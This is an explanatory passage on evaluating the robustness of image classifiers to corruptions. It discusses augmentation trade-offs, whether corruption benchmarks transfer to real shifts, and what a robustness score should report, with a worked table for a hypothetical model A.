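Augmentation can also reduce robustness to some corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training improve robustness to corruptions that alter fine detail, such as noise, but reduce robustness to those that alter broad patterns of light and dark, such as fog. AutoAugment improved results on all but one of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, even though its designers tuned it only for accuracy on clean images.

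Researchers disagree about whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) found that the methods that help on ImageNet-C also help on real blurry images, so it describes the benchmark as a proxy for real-world robustness. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to averaged image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet data collection.

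These results are compatible if gains carry over only to similar shifts, as Mintun and colleagues suggest. Real blur looks much like artificial blur, but the difference between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 is not a visible distortion.

Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like any other data, with one set for developing a method and a dissimilar set for the final test. Windmann and colleagues' benchmark uses a version of this split, in which methods may train on seven families of sensor faults and are scored on eight others. The two sets are deliberately related, so a good score shows that a method can handle faults similar to those in training, but not that it can handle arbitrary faults. A hidden test set also becomes less reliable once developers start choosing methods by their results on it.

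### What to state with a score

A reader can check a robustness score only if the evaluator publishes the choices behind it together with the underlying results. The right-hand column gives the entries for model A, assuming 1,000 test photographs:

| Item | Entry for model A |
|---|---|
| Axis | Blur levels 0 to 4, placed one unit apart |
| Range | Level 0 to level 4, including sharp photographs |
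| Weights | 1/8 for levels 0 and 4, 1/4 for each level between them |
| Divisor | None; chance accuracy is 0.10 |
| Curve | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Worst result | 0.40, at level 4 |
| Interval | 0.725 to 0.763, from resampling whole photographs; one trained model |

When a score combines several kinds of shift, the evaluator should report these entries and the weight for each kind. The evaluator should also disclose whether the developer used any of the tested shifts, or similar ones, to train or choose the model.

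The full results take up little space in an appendix. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026), which compares ways of measuring a classifier's uncertainty, lists results for all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with standard errors over ten training seeds. Readers can therefore apply their own weights.

With these entries, the developer can justifiably say about model A: "The model sorts an estimated 74% of our test photographs correctly, averaged over blur levels 0 to 4 with equal weight on each part of the range. Its accuracy falls from 95% without blur to 40% at level 4."

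The score does not justify the claim that "the model is 74% robust, so it will sort at least 74% of users' photographs correctly." This claim treats an average as a minimum, although accuracy at level 4 is only 40%. It also assumes that users' photographs have the same mix of blur as the test and no other kind of shift.
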